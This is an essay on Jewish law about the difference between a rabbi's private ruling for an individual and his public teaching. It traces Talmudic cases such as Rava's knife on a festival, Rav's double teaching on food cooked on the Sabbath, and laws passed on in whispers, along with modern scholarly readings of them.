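# Rulings for an individual case and general teaching in Jewish law

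## What a rabbinic ruling is, and how it differs from teaching

Halakha is Jewish religious law. It covers ritual, family, civil and criminal matters, including what an observant Jew may eat, whom she may marry and how a court should divide a disputed debt. Someone who does not know what the law requires of her asks a rabbi. Often he would give anyone the same answer, but on some questions a rabbi will tell one person that she may do a thing and decline to say so to a full synagogue. Jewish jurists have discussed this difference since antiquity and have terms for it. To follow their discussion, one needs to know what sources a rabbi works from and why those sources so often leave him a choice.

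### Law without a final court

Rabbinic tradition holds that God gave Moses a written Torah, the first five books of the Hebrew Bible, and an oral explanation of it. Early in the third century CE, Rabbi Judah the Prince edited the Mishnah, an outline of that oral tradition arranged by topic. Broyde and Pill (2019), in *Building the Set Table*, a study of how the later codes came about, call it more a digest than a code, since Judah included rival opinions on many points and usually left the reader to infer which one prevails. Rabbis in Palestine and Persia spent centuries analysing the Mishnah, and editors attached the record of their discussions, the Gemara, to its text. The Mishnah and Gemara together make up the Talmud. There are two Talmuds, and Barer and Mayse, writing in the *Journal of Textual Reasoning*, date the Palestinian one to about 400 and the Babylonian one to about 600. The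 Babylonian Talmud carries more authority, and "the Talmud" on its own refers to it.

Most debates in the Talmud end without a verdict, so a newcomer looking up a rule there will probably be disappointed. Its rabbis propose, object and bring counter-proofs. The tradition attributes the lack of verdicts to the loss of the Sanhedrin, a high court that settled disputes by majority vote. It stopped functioning as the supreme authority after the Romans destroyed Jerusalem in 70 CE, and nothing with the same power replaced it. Broyde and Pill compare Jewish law since then to a United States with its fifty state supreme courts and thirteen federal circuits but no Supreme Court above them.

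Codifiers tried to fix this. Maimonides (1135–1204) wrote a code of a thousand chapters in which every question has one correct answer, but most of the great commentators after him chose not to work that way. In the sixteenth century Joseph Karo tried again with the *Shulchan Aruch*, written in Hebrew simple enough for young students to memorise. Karo leaned towards the practice of Sephardic Jews, whose traditions come from Spain and North Africa. Moses Isserles of Kraków then added glosses with the customs of Ashkenazi Jews, from Germany, France and eastern Europe, and often cited two contradictory views without indicating which he preferred. Nearly all later discussion centres on this combined book, which gives more than one answer on many points.

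A rabbi whose rulings on practical questions people follow is called a decisor (in Hebrew, *posek*), and his written answer to a particular question is a responsum. Decisors have been writing responsa to individuals and whole communities since the Middle Ages, and Solomon ben Aderet of Spain alone wrote thousands. Unlike a codifier, who writes for any reader, a decisor writing a responsum answers a correspondent who has told him what happened and usually why it matters.

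### Torah law and rabbinic law

How far a decisor can bend a rule for his correspondent depends a good deal on where the rule came from. Torah law is the set of rules that the tradition traces to the Torah, and rabbinic law is the set that the rabbis added, many of them to keep people well away from breaking Torah law. Both are binding, and an observant Jew ordinarily keeps both without thinking about which is which, but the difference matters when something goes wrong.

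No one may use an egg laid on the Sabbath or a festival until the day is over. According to one ruling in the Talmud, if such an egg is mixed with a thousand permitted ones and nobody can tell which it is, all of them are forbidden. Schwartz (2009), in *Babylonian Talmud, Betza 3a*, explains that this makes sense for Rabbah, who took the ban on the egg to be Torah law, because one must be strict when in doubt about Torah law. Rav Yosef and Rabbi Yitzhak thought that the rabbis had made the ban. In their view, each egg raises a doubt about rabbinic law, which one resolves leniently, so the ruling seems mistaken. Whether the eggs may be used therefore depends on whether the ban comes from the Torah or the rabbis, and that can itself be disputed.

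The leniency for rabbinic doubts applies only after other ways of settling the facts have failed. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Safek Sefeika (I)*, a lesson from an Israeli academy, lists several of these ways: what is true of the majority, what state the thing was last known to be in, how people normally behave, and what lies nearby. Halacha2Go's *But it’s only a D’Rabbanan, anyway!*, a short guide for lay readers, restricts the leniency to people who already find themselves in doubt, so a person may not enter a doubtful situation on purpose to benefit from it. It adds that someone who is in doubt only because she has not looked into the matter should do so first.

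Other grounds for bending a rule also depend on whether the rule is rabbinic or comes from the Torah. Peace in the family and respect for parents can sometimes displace rabbinic law but not Torah law, according to Practical Halacha, a guide that advises readers to take such cases to a rabbi. Human dignity overrides the duty to obey rabbinic rules, as an essay in *Rabbinic-lay relations in Jewish law*, edited by Jacob and Zemer, points out. According to a Talmudic maxim, dignity overrides a prohibition in the Torah, but the rabbis who discuss the maxim identify that prohibition as a single verse, the command not to turn aside from the verdict that the judges declare, which is the basis of the rabbis' own authority. Torah law does yield to saving a life, with murder, adultery and idol worship as the main exceptions, and in rare emergencies authorities have suspended a rule for the needs of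 the hour.

### Studying, teaching and ruling

A rabbi can study a legal opinion without applying it. Rabbis prize study for its own sake, and much of the Talmud has no practical use. Posen Library's *Characteristic Features of Ancient Rabbinic Halakhah* mentions the detailed procedure for executions, which the rabbis worked out although they had no power to execute anyone, and an unanswered question about whether a mouse or a marten might have carried leavened bread into a house before Passover. Students also argued for positions they knew to be wrong. Posen Library's *Conflicting Interpretations of the Law* includes a passage about a gifted student at Yavneh, a centre of learning after the fall of Jerusalem, who could give a hundred and fifty reasons why a creeping animal that the Torah classes as impure is pure. His listeners were not supposed to act on them. Rabbi Meir could argue so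 well for either side of such a question that his colleagues could not fully work out his view.

A rabbi who holds an opinion on the law can teach it in public, which in Talmudic times he did in a lecture to the whole community (in Aramaic, *pirka*). He can also give a ruling based on it, which means telling someone what to do when she asks him.

A passage in the Talmudic tractate Ta'anit distinguishes public teaching, private instruction and silent toleration. The rabbis disagree about which services on a fast day should include the priests' blessing. Rav holds that the law follows Rabbi Meir's opinion, Rava that the custom follows it, and Rabbi Yochanan that the people act according to it. The Gemara gives each phrase a different meaning. In the English version that Kol Nefesh, a British synagogue, provides for study, "the law" means that rabbis teach the ruling in their public lectures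 on the Sabbath. "Custom" means that they do not lecture on it but will instruct someone accordingly if he asks. Where "the people act" so, rabbis do not instruct anyone to do it but will not correct a person who already has. A rabbi who gives a ruling privately but leaves it out of his lecture is therefore not being inconsistent or evasive. The Talmud also has a label for valid law that rabbis hold back from giving out, "the law is so, but we do not instruct thus". On a reading of the medieval commentator Rashi that the 5 Towns Jewish Times describes, rabbis withhold such law from the public but may still give it to some individuals.

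One historian argues that the Babylonian rabbis lectured mostly on ritual law. They taught ordinary people little civil law, the law of debts, damages and property, and did not promulgate it. Their courts had no advocates, and the judges had wide discretion to follow their sense of justice. The historian thinks self-interest explains only part of this. The rabbis' exclusive knowledge of the law did help them keep the judgeships and the privileges the Persian government had granted them. But they also believed that a litigant who knew the law could look for a loophole, or adjust his account of the facts to fit the rule he needed. They recognised that judges could abuse their private knowledge too, and criticised and threatened those who used it to decide arbitrarily. Babylonia also had a much older tradition of unwritten law, in which judges were to reach a just result on the facts without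 being strictly bound by a code.

The rabbis benefited from secrecy, so their explanation for it deserves some skepticism. Their point about litigants is still serious, and it helps explain why ritual law was taught openly. A cook has no opponent in court, and if she does not know the rules about meat and milk, she will break them. She also seems to gain nothing by lying about her pots, though this turns out not to be always true.

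### One pot, several answers

Jewish law forbids cooking or eating meat and milk together, and it holds that a hot pot absorbs the taste of food into its walls. Observant households therefore keep separate pots for meat and dairy. If someone heats milk in a meat pot, they may ask a rabbi whether the family can still drink the milk.

*Used a dairy pot for meat or vice versa*, a chapter in a current manual for ordination students, says a rabbi needs to find out whether the pot has held hot meat in the last twenty-four hours. After that, the taste in its walls counts as spoiled and can no longer make a food forbidden, unless the food is sharp. If the taste is still fresh, the milk must amount to at least sixty times the meat taste the pot absorbed. In the manual's example, someone cooks 100 grams of meat in 1,000 grams of water, in a pot weighing 500 grams. Water and pot share the meat's taste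 in proportion to their weight, so the pot takes a third of it, about 33 grams. Within a day the same person heats 2,000 grams of milk in the pot. Sixty times 33 is just under 2,000, so the milk is permitted.

That answer depends on her remembering how much meat there was. If she does not know, she has to measure the milk against the whole body of the pot, and two litres will not be enough. Two neighbours with identical pots, milk and circumstances could therefore ask the same rabbi the same question and get opposite answers, because only one of them remembers the amount of meat.

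The ruling on the lid depends even more on who is asking. Suppose the milk cooked under a clean meat lid that had not touched hot meat for over a day. By the letter of the law, the milk is permitted. Some Ashkenazi communities still treat any such lid as if it had touched hot meat within the past day, and Isserles kept this custom even though he saw no logic in it. Other communities never adopted it, and according to the manual, people should follow their own community's custom. But even in a strict community, a rabbi may be lenient if the family needs the food for the Sabbath, if throwing it out would cause a loss, or if there is some other ground for leniency. So he has to ask which community the questioner belongs to, whether the food is needed for the Sabbath, and how large the loss would be.

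A rabbi may also take guests into account when he rules. *All About Honor in Halacha*, from Jerusalem's Ohr Somayach academy, lists the arrival of guests, great loss and the needs of the Sabbath as factors that can tip a complicated kosher question towards leniency. Later authorities disagreed about whether poor guests count. The *Tosafot Yom Tov* allowed the leniency only for guests whom a host would want to impress. The *Minchat Yaakov* objected that Abraham gave the highest honours to three strangers whom he took for poor wanderers, and most authorities do regard feeding the poor as hospitality as well as charity.

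Need can also change the answer before the cooking starts. Ordinarily no one may set out to cook meat in a dairy pot, however long the pot has stood unused. But the manual allows it on a Friday afternoon before the Sabbath if there is no other pot in the house and the cook has used this one for something neither meat nor dairy since the old taste went stale.

### What happens when people repeat the answer

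Suppose that a woman in one of the strict communities puts a meat lid on a pot of milk on a Friday afternoon, and the rabbi tells her to serve the food. The next Tuesday her neighbour, who has plenty of other food in the house, does the same thing and remembers hearing that the rabbi allows it. Even if she quotes him word for word, she is wrong about what he would have told her, because his answer was correct only on account of the Sabbath, which is not a factor on Tuesday.

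Telling people to stop repeating answers would not work, because asking takes time and can be embarrassing, and what a respected rabbi told somebody else is decent evidence of the law. Decisors do the same thing on a larger scale when they cite responsa that earlier rabbis wrote to strangers. The internet has only made it quicker. Cohen (2022), in *Absorbed flavors in a hechsher one does not rely on*, replied to a guest whose friend normally ate food with a kosher certification that the guest did not accept. The friend had cooked him acceptable meat, but in the pot he used for his usual food. Cohen allowed the guest to disregard the taste in the pot if the friend used only food certified to a stricter standard. The website publishes the exchange publicly, and a hurried reader could easily remember the permission and miss the condition.

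A rabbi could try to deal with this by always stating his conditions in full. This works fairly well for pots, as the manual shows, because anyone can check a clock or weigh milk. It works less well when the condition is "great loss", because a cook who knows that loss brings leniency has a reason to describe hers as great. She is then in much the same position as the Babylonian litigant. And if a leniency is only for people who did not plan on it, announcing it encourages people to plan on it.

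He could also give everybody the strict answer, but then some families would throw away a Sabbath dinner that the law allowed them to eat, which would be hardest on the poorer ones. Or he could answer the woman and leave the matter out of his lecture, as the rabbis in Ta'anit would do with a custom, and this works as long as she does not pass the answer on.

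## Rava's knife: law that is true but not taught

A rabbi who worries about how people will take his answer can also follow the law himself without stating it. The Talmud has two short stories about rabbis who seem to have done this. In both, someone catches a rabbi with a knife on a festival and asks what he is doing.

### The knife and the basket

Jews may cook on a festival but not on the Sabbath. The permission rests on Exodus 12:16, which bans work on the festival except for preparing what people eat, and adds that "that alone may be done for you". The rabbis' interpretations of this verse are in the tractate Beitzah, which is available in English on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. Most of the early rabbis emphasized "that" and held that a person may prepare the food but not work on the tools, so he may slaughter a calf but not sharpen the knife. Rabbi Judah, a second-century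 rabbi (not the Judah who edited the Mishnah), emphasized "for you" and took it to cover all of a person's needs, including tools. To account for "that", he permitted work on tools only if nobody could have done it before the festival. A person may therefore fix a knife that gets nicked on the festival itself, but not one that was already nicked the day before.

The Mishnah's rule follows the majority, who hold that no one may sharpen a knife on a festival, though running one knife over another is allowed. Later in Babylonia, Rava told Rav Hisda that people were teaching in Rav Hisda's name that the law follows Rabbi Judah. Rav Hisda was delighted and hoped they would credit him with everything as good as that.

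Hadran's *Beitzah 28*, a page for people who study the Talmud a leaf a day, gives the story in Aramaic and English. Rav Nehemya was standing before Rava on a festival while Rava ran a knife over the rim of a basket. Rav Nehemya asked whether Rava was sharpening the knife or removing the fat, and Rava said he was removing the fat. Rav Nehemya thought he could see that Rava was sharpening it, and concluded that Rava held that this is the law, but we do not teach it. Abaye tells an almost identical story about his own teacher, Rabbah, who used the edge of a millstone.

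Rava had picked a safe excuse when he said he was only cleaning the knife. The Gemara preserves four versions of a ruling about knives by Shmuel, an earlier rabbi. All four allow a person to remove fat from a knife with something gentler than a sharpening stone, but only two also allow him to sharpen it that way.

Rava may really have been cleaning the knife. Neither he nor Rabbah states the maxim in these stories. Their companions attribute it to them, judging by how the knife was moving and perhaps by what they already knew of their teachers' opinions. It is also odd that Rava would hide a leniency he had just reported people teaching in Rav Hisda's name. Ravitsky (2018), in *עמדות הלכתיות כמוסות בספרות התלמוד*, a Hebrew article on concealed legal positions in the Talmud, reads Rava's remark to Rav Hisda as asking whether he may teach this in public in Rav Hisda's name, and suggests that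 Rava asked because he had doubts about doing so. That is possible, but Rav Hisda's answer sounds like a yes. Rava may have been willing to teach the principle but not wanted anyone to report seeing him sharpen a knife on a festival.

### Why keep quiet about a knife?

Medieval commentators accepted that the maxim applied to the knife but gave different reasons. According to Rashi, Rabbi Judah's permission is the law for everyone, but rabbis don't teach it publicly. If people heard that one may sharpen a knife on a festival, they would stop sharpening it the day before, which Rabbi Judah required.

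In his code, Maimonides forbids using an ordinary sharpener on a festival but permits sharpening a knife on wood, earthenware or a rock. Under his ruling, rabbis do not teach this permission to the public, in case people go on to use a sharpener. *SHARPENING A KNIFE ON YOM TOV*, a set of study notes from dafyomi.co.il, adds another limit from the same ruling. The knife must still cut when someone presses hard, or have only a dent. If it no longer cuts at all, its owner may not sharpen it even on wood.

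The notes also report that commentators disagreed about which law on knives Maimonides was keeping out of public lectures. Some say that he and Isaac Alfasi, an eleventh-century codifier, both accepted Rabbi Judah's view and kept it quiet. The *Magid Mishneh*, a commentary on Maimonides, holds that both men rejected Rabbi Judah's view because the Gemara's discussion and several anonymous rulings in the Mishnah go against it. If that is right, the rabbis were withholding only a minor permission to use an unusual tool. Maimonides also put the permission in a code that anyone could read, along with the instruction not to teach it in public.

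On either explanation, a person who knows the law may sharpen a knife that qualifies. Rashi and Maimonides both speak only of teaching the public, but Rava would not give Rav Nehemya a direct answer even in private. Perhaps he took a stricter view of the maxim than they did, or he expected Rav Nehemya to repeat what he heard, as Rav Nehemya did.

Ravitsky points to a similar story in the tractate Menachot. Ravina was sitting before Rav Ashi, who after dark put on tefillin, the leather boxes of scripture that Jewish men wear for weekday prayer. Here too the student concluded that his teacher was acting on a law he would not teach.

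Another case from Beitzah involves an outright prohibition rather than an evasive reply. Shmuel ruled that a woman may not measure out flour for her dough on a festival, although a teaching from his own school permitted it. Abaye reconciled the two by saying that Shmuel was teaching what people should do in practice. Ravitsky counts this as the same principle, although the passage does not use the phrase. A woman who asked Shmuel would have been told no, and could not have guessed that the law permitted it.

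### Rabbis who would rather have taught it

The rabbis disagreed about whether to leave some permissive rulings untaught. They banned certain inspections by lamplight on the Sabbath because someone who wants a better look may tilt the lamp to make it burn brighter, which breaks the Sabbath. The Gemara asks whether a casual servant may check the household's cups and plates by an oil lamp. On Rashi's reading, a servant with a permanent post fears his employer, so he looks hard and is likely to tilt the lamp, while a casual servant looks less carefully. But an oil lamp may still tempt the casual servant, since oil does not have the smell that keeps people away from a naphtha lamp. Rav and Rabbi Yirmiya bar Abba both answered that the law permits the check, but Rav said we do not instruct people accordingly and Rabbi Yirmiya said we do.

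When Rabbi Yirmiya later visited Rav Assi, his attendant began checking the dishes by the lamp. Rav Assi's wife objected that her husband did not do this. Rav Assi told her to leave the man alone, because he was following his own teacher. From this Ravitsky infers that Rav's ban on instructing was much wider than the one about knives, and that Rav Assi would not have told even his own casual servant, let alone a congregation, that he might use the lamp. Maimonides similarly wrote that one does not instruct "him", the servant, to check by a lamp of olive oil although it is permitted, but his concern was that the servant would take some of the oil.

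Ravitsky finds Rashi's explanation strange. If a casual servant is so unlikely to tilt the lamp that the law lets him use it, the risk of his tilting it should not be a reason to keep the ruling from him. One answer is that telling him makes him more likely to tilt it. A servant who has never heard that he may use the lamp will probably be nervous around it, and so more careful. Once a rabbi has approved, he has less reason to be careful. Rabbi Yirmiya presumably did not believe that hearing the rule would change a casual servant's behavior so much.

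Rava himself favored openness in a similar dispute. God tells Joshua that the book of the Torah must not depart from his mouth, and that he must study it day and night. Rabbi Yohanan taught, in the name of Rabbi Shimon bar Yohai, that a person fulfils this merely by reciting the Shema, a few biblical passages, every morning and evening. He added that one must not say so in front of an *am ha'aretz*, someone outside the circle of scholars, but Rava said that it was a good deed to tell him. According to Rashi, Rabbi Yohanan expected the man to decide that the Shema was enough and not to train his sons in Torah. Rava expected him to think that if so little study earns such a reward, a full day of it must earn far more, and to send his sons to learn.

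Neither of them had any way to check. Nothing in Rashi's explanation suggests they disagreed about what the verse required or whether rabbis may hold back a law. If Rava did hide his reason for running a knife over a basket, he probably expected people to misuse that particular leniency if it became widely known. He does not seem to have thought that ordinary people should hear less law in general.

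Silence can also protect people from a worse breach. One example is a traveller who is still on the road with his purse when night falls on a Friday. Carrying it four cubits, roughly two metres, through a public place breaks Torah law. The rabbis were sure that nobody would abandon his money, and that if they allowed him nothing he would carry it. So they let him hand it to a gentile or put it on his donkey. The Gemara considers several other options and asks what he should do if none of them is available. Rabbi Yitzhak replied that there was another way, but the sages did not want to reveal it. Later rabbis worked out that he may carry the purse less than four cubits at a time, and explained that the sages kept this secret for fear that he would end up carrying it the full four.

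The sages made the other permissions public and withheld this one for the same reason, to stop people carrying their purses home. A donkey can carry the purse without any counting, but a frightened man carrying it himself in the dark may not stop every few steps. This may not be a case of withheld law, though. According to Rashi and the Tosafot, a set of medieval glosses, the sages forbade carrying the purse in short stretches, at least when a gentile could take it.

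### The zealot who asks first

The maxim has far more serious consequences in tractate Sanhedrin. According to the Mishnah, if a Jewish man has sex with an Aramean woman, meaning a gentile, zealots may strike him down. The model is Phinehas, who kills an Israelite named Zimri together with a Midianite woman in the Book of Numbers. Rav Hisda, who was pleased about the knives, ruled that if a zealot comes to consult the court, the court does not instruct him to do it. Rabbah bar bar Hannah reported the same ruling from Rabbi Yohanan.

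According to Rashi, the zealot comes to the court while the act is still going on. If he had not stopped to ask, he could have killed the man without breaking the law. The law gives him little protection, though. In the Gemara's discussion, if Zimri had turned round and killed Phinehas first, Zimri would not have been liable.

Ravitsky thinks the reason for the refusal is obvious. A zealot takes over the work of a court in a matter of life and death, and skips the evidence, the trial and the sentence. Carelessness about details, which was the worry with knives and lamps, has little to do with it. The judges don't instruct him because saying yes would mean ordering an execution without a trial, while saying that no zealot may ever act would contradict the Mishnah.

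### Wozner's two rules

The legal scholar Shai Wozner offered a general account of the maxim in two articles from 2010 and 2011, and summarises it in *ציוויים מדומים, שקרים מועילים ואמון הציבור* (2022), a Hebrew article about commands that only appear to bind. He uses a distinction between conduct rules, which tell people how to act, and decision rules, which tell officials how to judge. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had applied this distinction to criminal law.

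In Wozner's account, the conduct rule that binds a person may require him to do X, while a court or decisor, if asked, will answer Y. Wozner argues that the person should still do X, and that the authority does not want him to do Y. The authority answers Y to send a message to society or to protect the standing of the court.

This explains how a rabbi can hold that the law permits an act, refuse to permit it, and do it himself. If Y were meant to govern everyone's behaviour, Rava would have been breaking his own ruling. On Wozner's account he was following X, and Rav Nehemya, who worked this out, could presumably have done the same. The account also fits the zealot, since the judges may believe that he is allowed to act and still have good reason not to tell him so.

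But Rashi's comment on the zealot points the other way. He writes that the law applies only to someone who acts out of his own zeal, without consulting anyone. Meir Abulafia, a medieval Spanish authority whom Ravitsky also cites, reasons that a man who consults the court becomes its agent, and the law about zealots does not cover agents. If they are right, the court states the law correctly when it tells the zealot "no", because he lost his permission to act when he asked.

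The difference would matter if a zealot asked, was refused, and killed the man anyway. On Wozner's account he still seems to have followed the rule that applied to him, while on Rashi's and Abulafia's he has killed without licence. I would guess that most judges would prefer the second result, because otherwise the refusal would not protect anybody from a zealot who knew the law.

The refusal also seems likely to reduce the number of killings by zealots. A man who stops to consult a court may be calm enough to accept a refusal. If judges always refuse, the law permits only killings by people who acted without stopping to think.

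The case of the lamp is harder for Wozner to explain. Rav kept the permission from the servant because the servant might tilt the lamp. Rav wanted to control what the servant did that evening, and it would have made no sense to withhold the rule while expecting him to act on it. Ravitsky's general view fits this case better. He holds that the rabbis concealed laws mostly to steer the public's behaviour, and also to protect respect for the Torah and its scholars.

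Wozner and Ravitsky disagree less about the knife than they seem to. Suppose that a careful cook nicks her knife on the festival and asks a rabbi about it. He has no reason to object to her sharpening it, since she meets Rabbi Judah's condition. If he puts her off, it is because her neighbours may hear that he allowed it and stop checking their knives the day before. Wozner is right that the answer is not really aimed at her conduct, and Ravitsky is right that its message is about conduct, because it concerns what other people do. The cook is worse off, because she has to serve dinner with a blunt knife unless she already knows the law.

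In the 2022 article Wozner extends the maxim to acts that the rabbis banned only because they look bad. Fish blood, for example, is permitted, but people could mistake it for forbidden animal blood. Rav held that whatever the sages banned for the sake of appearances is forbidden even in one's innermost rooms. This is puzzling, since nobody is there to be misled. Medieval authorities explained that someone might be watching, or that a person who allows himself the act at home will eventually do it outside.

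Wozner proposes that Rav was telling decisors to rule that the act is forbidden everywhere, because some people would not follow a distinction between home and street and would come to take the law lightly. On his reading, the law actually permits the act in private, and someone who understands this may perhaps rely on it.

This is ingenious, but there is little evidence for it. Rav did not use the maxim here, and the Palestinian Talmud records that other authorities disagreed with him, so he may have held a stricter opinion. Wozner himself warns that anyone who decides alone that a ban is only for show takes a risk, because the duty may be real.

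### Why the category stays small

Nobody could rely on what a rabbi taught if any permission might have a hidden law behind it, or any prohibition a hidden exception. Ravitsky finds a fair number of concealed laws in the Talmud, and says he could have added more, but he considers them marginal. Jewish law is meant to shape how everyone lives, so by its nature it ought to be public. Ravitsky also doubts that Talmudic law generally accepts different rulings for different groups or individuals. It makes particular exceptions, as for an "important person", but the rabbis sometimes rejected such distinctions because they would make the law vary from case to case.

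Secrets are also difficult to keep in a culture that prizes asking questions. The Mishnah has a ruling of Rabbi Eliezer's about leather rubbed with oil from the sabbatical year, when people may use produce only for such things as eating and anointing the body. His colleagues reported him as saying that the owner must burn the leather. Rabbi Akiva, his student, told them to be quiet and said he would not tell them what Rabbi Eliezer really held. In the Palestinian Talmud, later rabbis tried to guess. Rabbi Yose thought that Rabbi Eliezer had cursed the man who did it, saying that his bones should burn. Rabbi Hizkiya, in the name of Rabbi Aha, thought that he had permitted it. Because Rabbi Akiva had announced that there was a secret, students were left with two opposite opinions in his teacher's name.

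Sometimes a rule stayed secret after everyone had forgotten why. Rabbi Oshaya asked Rabbi Judah Nesia, the grandson of the Mishnah's editor, whether one may move a chicken on a festival. Rabbi Judah whispered his answer, which on the usual reading was that one may, even if nobody has set the bird aside for slaughter. When Rabbi Oshaya asked why he was whispering, Rabbi Judah replied that he had heard the rule in a whisper and was passing it on the same way. It is hard to see what conduct the whispering guided or what message it sent.

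The habit continued into the Middle Ages. After slaughter, a butcher checks the animal's lungs for defects that would make the meat forbidden. Rashi held that if the lung goes missing before anyone has checked it, the meat is permitted, since most animals are sound. He added that one does not publicise this, presumably so that butchers would not stop checking. His own teachers disagreed with him about the law, and the dispute was bitter. The historian Israel Ta-Shma, whom Ravitsky quotes, describes a student of that period who pressed his teacher on a closely related question. The teacher scolded him severely. Later, once calm, he whispered to the student that if a thing is permitted but others treat it as forbidden, one may not permit it in front of them.

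## Rav's two answers about food cooked on the Sabbath

In nearly all of these cases, a rabbi kept a permission quiet. Rav, who would not tell the servant about the oil lamp, went further with food cooked on the Sabbath. He ruled leniently for his students but taught a stricter opinion when he lectured to the whole community.

### What to do with the food

The rabbis agree that a Jew may not cook on the Sabbath, but they disagree about what happens to the food if someone does. Hadran's page on Hullin 15, a leaf from the tractate on slaughter and meat, gives three early opinions, all of which depend on whether the cook acted deliberately or unwittingly. My Jewish Learning's *Chullin 15*, a guide to the same leaf, explains that a person cooks unwittingly if she does not know that it is the Sabbath or that cooking is forbidden then.

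| Opinion | If the cook acted unwittingly | If the cook acted deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbi Meir | He may eat the food at once | He must wait until the Sabbath is over |
| Rabbi Judah | He must wait until the Sabbath is over | He may never eat it |
| Rabbi Yohanan the Sandal-maker | He may never eat it, but others may after the Sabbath | Nobody may ever eat it |

If a man loses track of the days and boils a pot of lentils on Friday night, Rabbi Meir lets him eat them that night, while Rabbi Judah makes him wait until Saturday night. If he knew it was the Sabbath, Rabbi Meir makes him wait until Saturday night, and Rabbi Judah never lets him eat them. OU Torah's *Chullin* reads Rabbi Judah's permanent ban as applying only to the cook, so other people may eat the food after the Sabbath.

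### Rav silences a reciter

Babylonian academies had reciters, who memorised early teachings and repeated them aloud. One of them recited Rabbi Meir's opinion in front of Rav without naming Rabbi Meir, and Rav silenced him. The Talmud asks why, since siding with Rabbi Judah would not be a reason to stop someone from reciting a legitimate opposing opinion. Rav Hanan bar Ami also reported that Rav agreed with Rabbi Meir and ruled that way for his students, but taught Rabbi Judah's opinion at the public lecture because of the unlearned.

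The editors also reject the suggestion that the reciter had spoken up during the lecture and Rav did not want the crowd to hear him. A spokesman repeated the rabbi's words loudly, and the audience listened to the spokesman, so a stray remark from a reciter would have done no harm. In the end they accept Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak's explanation that the reciter had been talking about slaughter. Rav thought Rabbi Meir's leniency covered only food that a person could have chewed raw when the Sabbath began. That excludes a live cow, so the reciter had got the law wrong.

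No one in the passage objects to Rav's double teaching or defends it. It comes up only as evidence in an argument about something else, so the editors probably did not find it shocking.

### Whom Rav did not trust

Rav Hanan gives the reason only as "because of the unlearned" and doesn't say what Rav thought they would do. Hadran's English version adds that Rav feared they would come to treat the ban on Sabbath labour with disdain. Ravitsky suggests, more specifically, that the unlearned would forget the limits of the permission and let someone who had cooked deliberately eat his food as well.

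They might also have lied, since a rabbi cannot tell whether someone really forgot that it was the Sabbath. The sages had already had this problem with people who left a pot on the fire to go on cooking by itself. According to the notes on dafyomi.co.il, the law once let a person who had left the pot there unwittingly eat the food, just as it did for food cooked unwittingly. Many people then left their pots deliberately and said that they had forgotten, so the sages forbade the food even to those who really had forgotten.

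This makes Rav's worry look reasonable, but Rabbi Hila trusted the public more. Hadran's *Do we trust people to do the right thing* (2024) includes his remark that the sages suspected people of leaving a pot to cook, but not of cooking outright on the Sabbath, which was why they penalised the person who forgot a pot and spared the person who cooked by mistake. If Rabbi Hila was right, few people were telling the lie that Rav was guarding against.

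The sages and Rav also chose different remedies. The sages' decree about pots was public and applied to everyone, so an honest scholar who forgot his pot could not eat the food, and neither could people who only pretended to forget. Rav left the law unchanged but taught the lenient rule only to his students. His honest students could eat their food on the Sabbath, while an honest person who had heard only the public lecture waited until Saturday night.

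It is less clear what Rav would have told the shopkeeper if he had come alone. Rav Hanan contrasts "the unlearned" with the students, so Ravitsky takes the term to mean anyone outside the scholarly circle. He thinks Rav trusted the students to be careful. On that reading, Rav might have given the shopkeeper the strict answer in private too. Torah In Motion's *Chulin 15*, an essay on the same passage, presumes that anyone who took the trouble to discuss the question with Rav became his student for that purpose and was told to follow Rabbi Meir.

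### Rav and the scale in Ta'anit

The essay's guess fits the scale in Ta'anit, where a rabbi may teach an opinion in his lecture, give it only to an individual who asks, or give it to no one but let the act stand if someone has already followed it. The individual in that passage does not have to be a scholar. But on the middle step a rabbi only leaves the opinion out of his lecture, whereas Rav taught the contrary opinion in his.

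Rav also appears in the Ta'anit passage, where he ranked an opinion of Rabbi Meir's at the highest level. According to the text on Sefaria, priests do not give their blessing at the afternoon service on ordinary days because they may have been drinking at lunch. Nobody eats lunch on a fast day, so Rabbi Meir saw no reason to leave the blessing out. Rabbi Judah thought the sages had banned it at both the afternoon and closing services, even on fasts. Rabbi Yosei thought the ban covered only the afternoon service, because people pray it every day and could confuse a fast with a weekday. The editors finally decided in favor of Rabbi Yosei.

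So Rav sided with Rabbi Meir both times but taught Rabbi Meir's view publicly only once. He does not explain the difference, but an obvious possible reason is that nobody gains anything by pretending to qualify for an extra blessing.

Rabbis still use something like the bottom step. Torah In Motion describes a 1960 responsum by Moshe Feinstein, a leading American decisor. A Manhattan rabbi had asked him whether to protest against a plan for an *eruv*, a symbolic enclosure that allows people to carry things outdoors on the Sabbath. Feinstein believed that anyone who relied on it would be breaking the Sabbath, and would not support it. But great rabbis had permitted such an enclosure, and he did not see how one could protest against them. His reason, deference to colleagues, differs from the ones in Ta'anit, but in practice he too would not tell people to carry and left alone the rabbis who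 did.

### Laws passed on in whispers

Rav hid a law from people who might abuse it. Ravitsky also collects laws that rabbis hid from other scholars, and the reasons for these are more varied.

Tradition credits Ezra, the biblical scribe, with a rule that a man who has had a seminal emission must immerse in a ritual bath before he studies Torah. An easier alternative was to have nine *kav* of water, a fairly small amount, poured over him. Nahum of Gimzo whispered this to Rabbi Akiva, who whispered it to his student Ben Azzai. In one version, Ben Azzai then went out and taught it to his own students in the market. Two later rabbis in Palestine disagreed about the wording, and in the other version Ben Azzai whispered it too.

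In the version where Ben Azzai taught the rule openly, he did so because the trouble of going to the bath was keeping men from their studies, and from sleeping with their wives and having children. In the version where he whispered it, he did so to keep scholars from being with their wives all the time, like roosters. The rule was valid either way, so a scholar who knew it did nothing wrong by using the water. Those who whispered it used the inconvenience of the bath to encourage scholars to be more restrained than the law required. This secrecy is harder to defend than Rav's lecture, because it did not protect any law.

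Rabbi Akiva kept other secrets for his teacher Rabbi Eliezer besides the one about oiled leather. Colleagues told him that Rabbi Eliezer used to compare eating the bread of Samaritans, a neighbouring people whom the rabbis did not regard as full Jews, to eating pork. He again told them to be silent and would not say what Rabbi Eliezer really held. As with the leather, later rabbis guessed in opposite directions. Rabbi Yose thought the hidden opinion forbade marrying the daughter of an unlearned man. Rabbi Hizkiya reported that Rabbi Eliezer had allowed eating the Samaritans' leavened food as soon as Passover was over.

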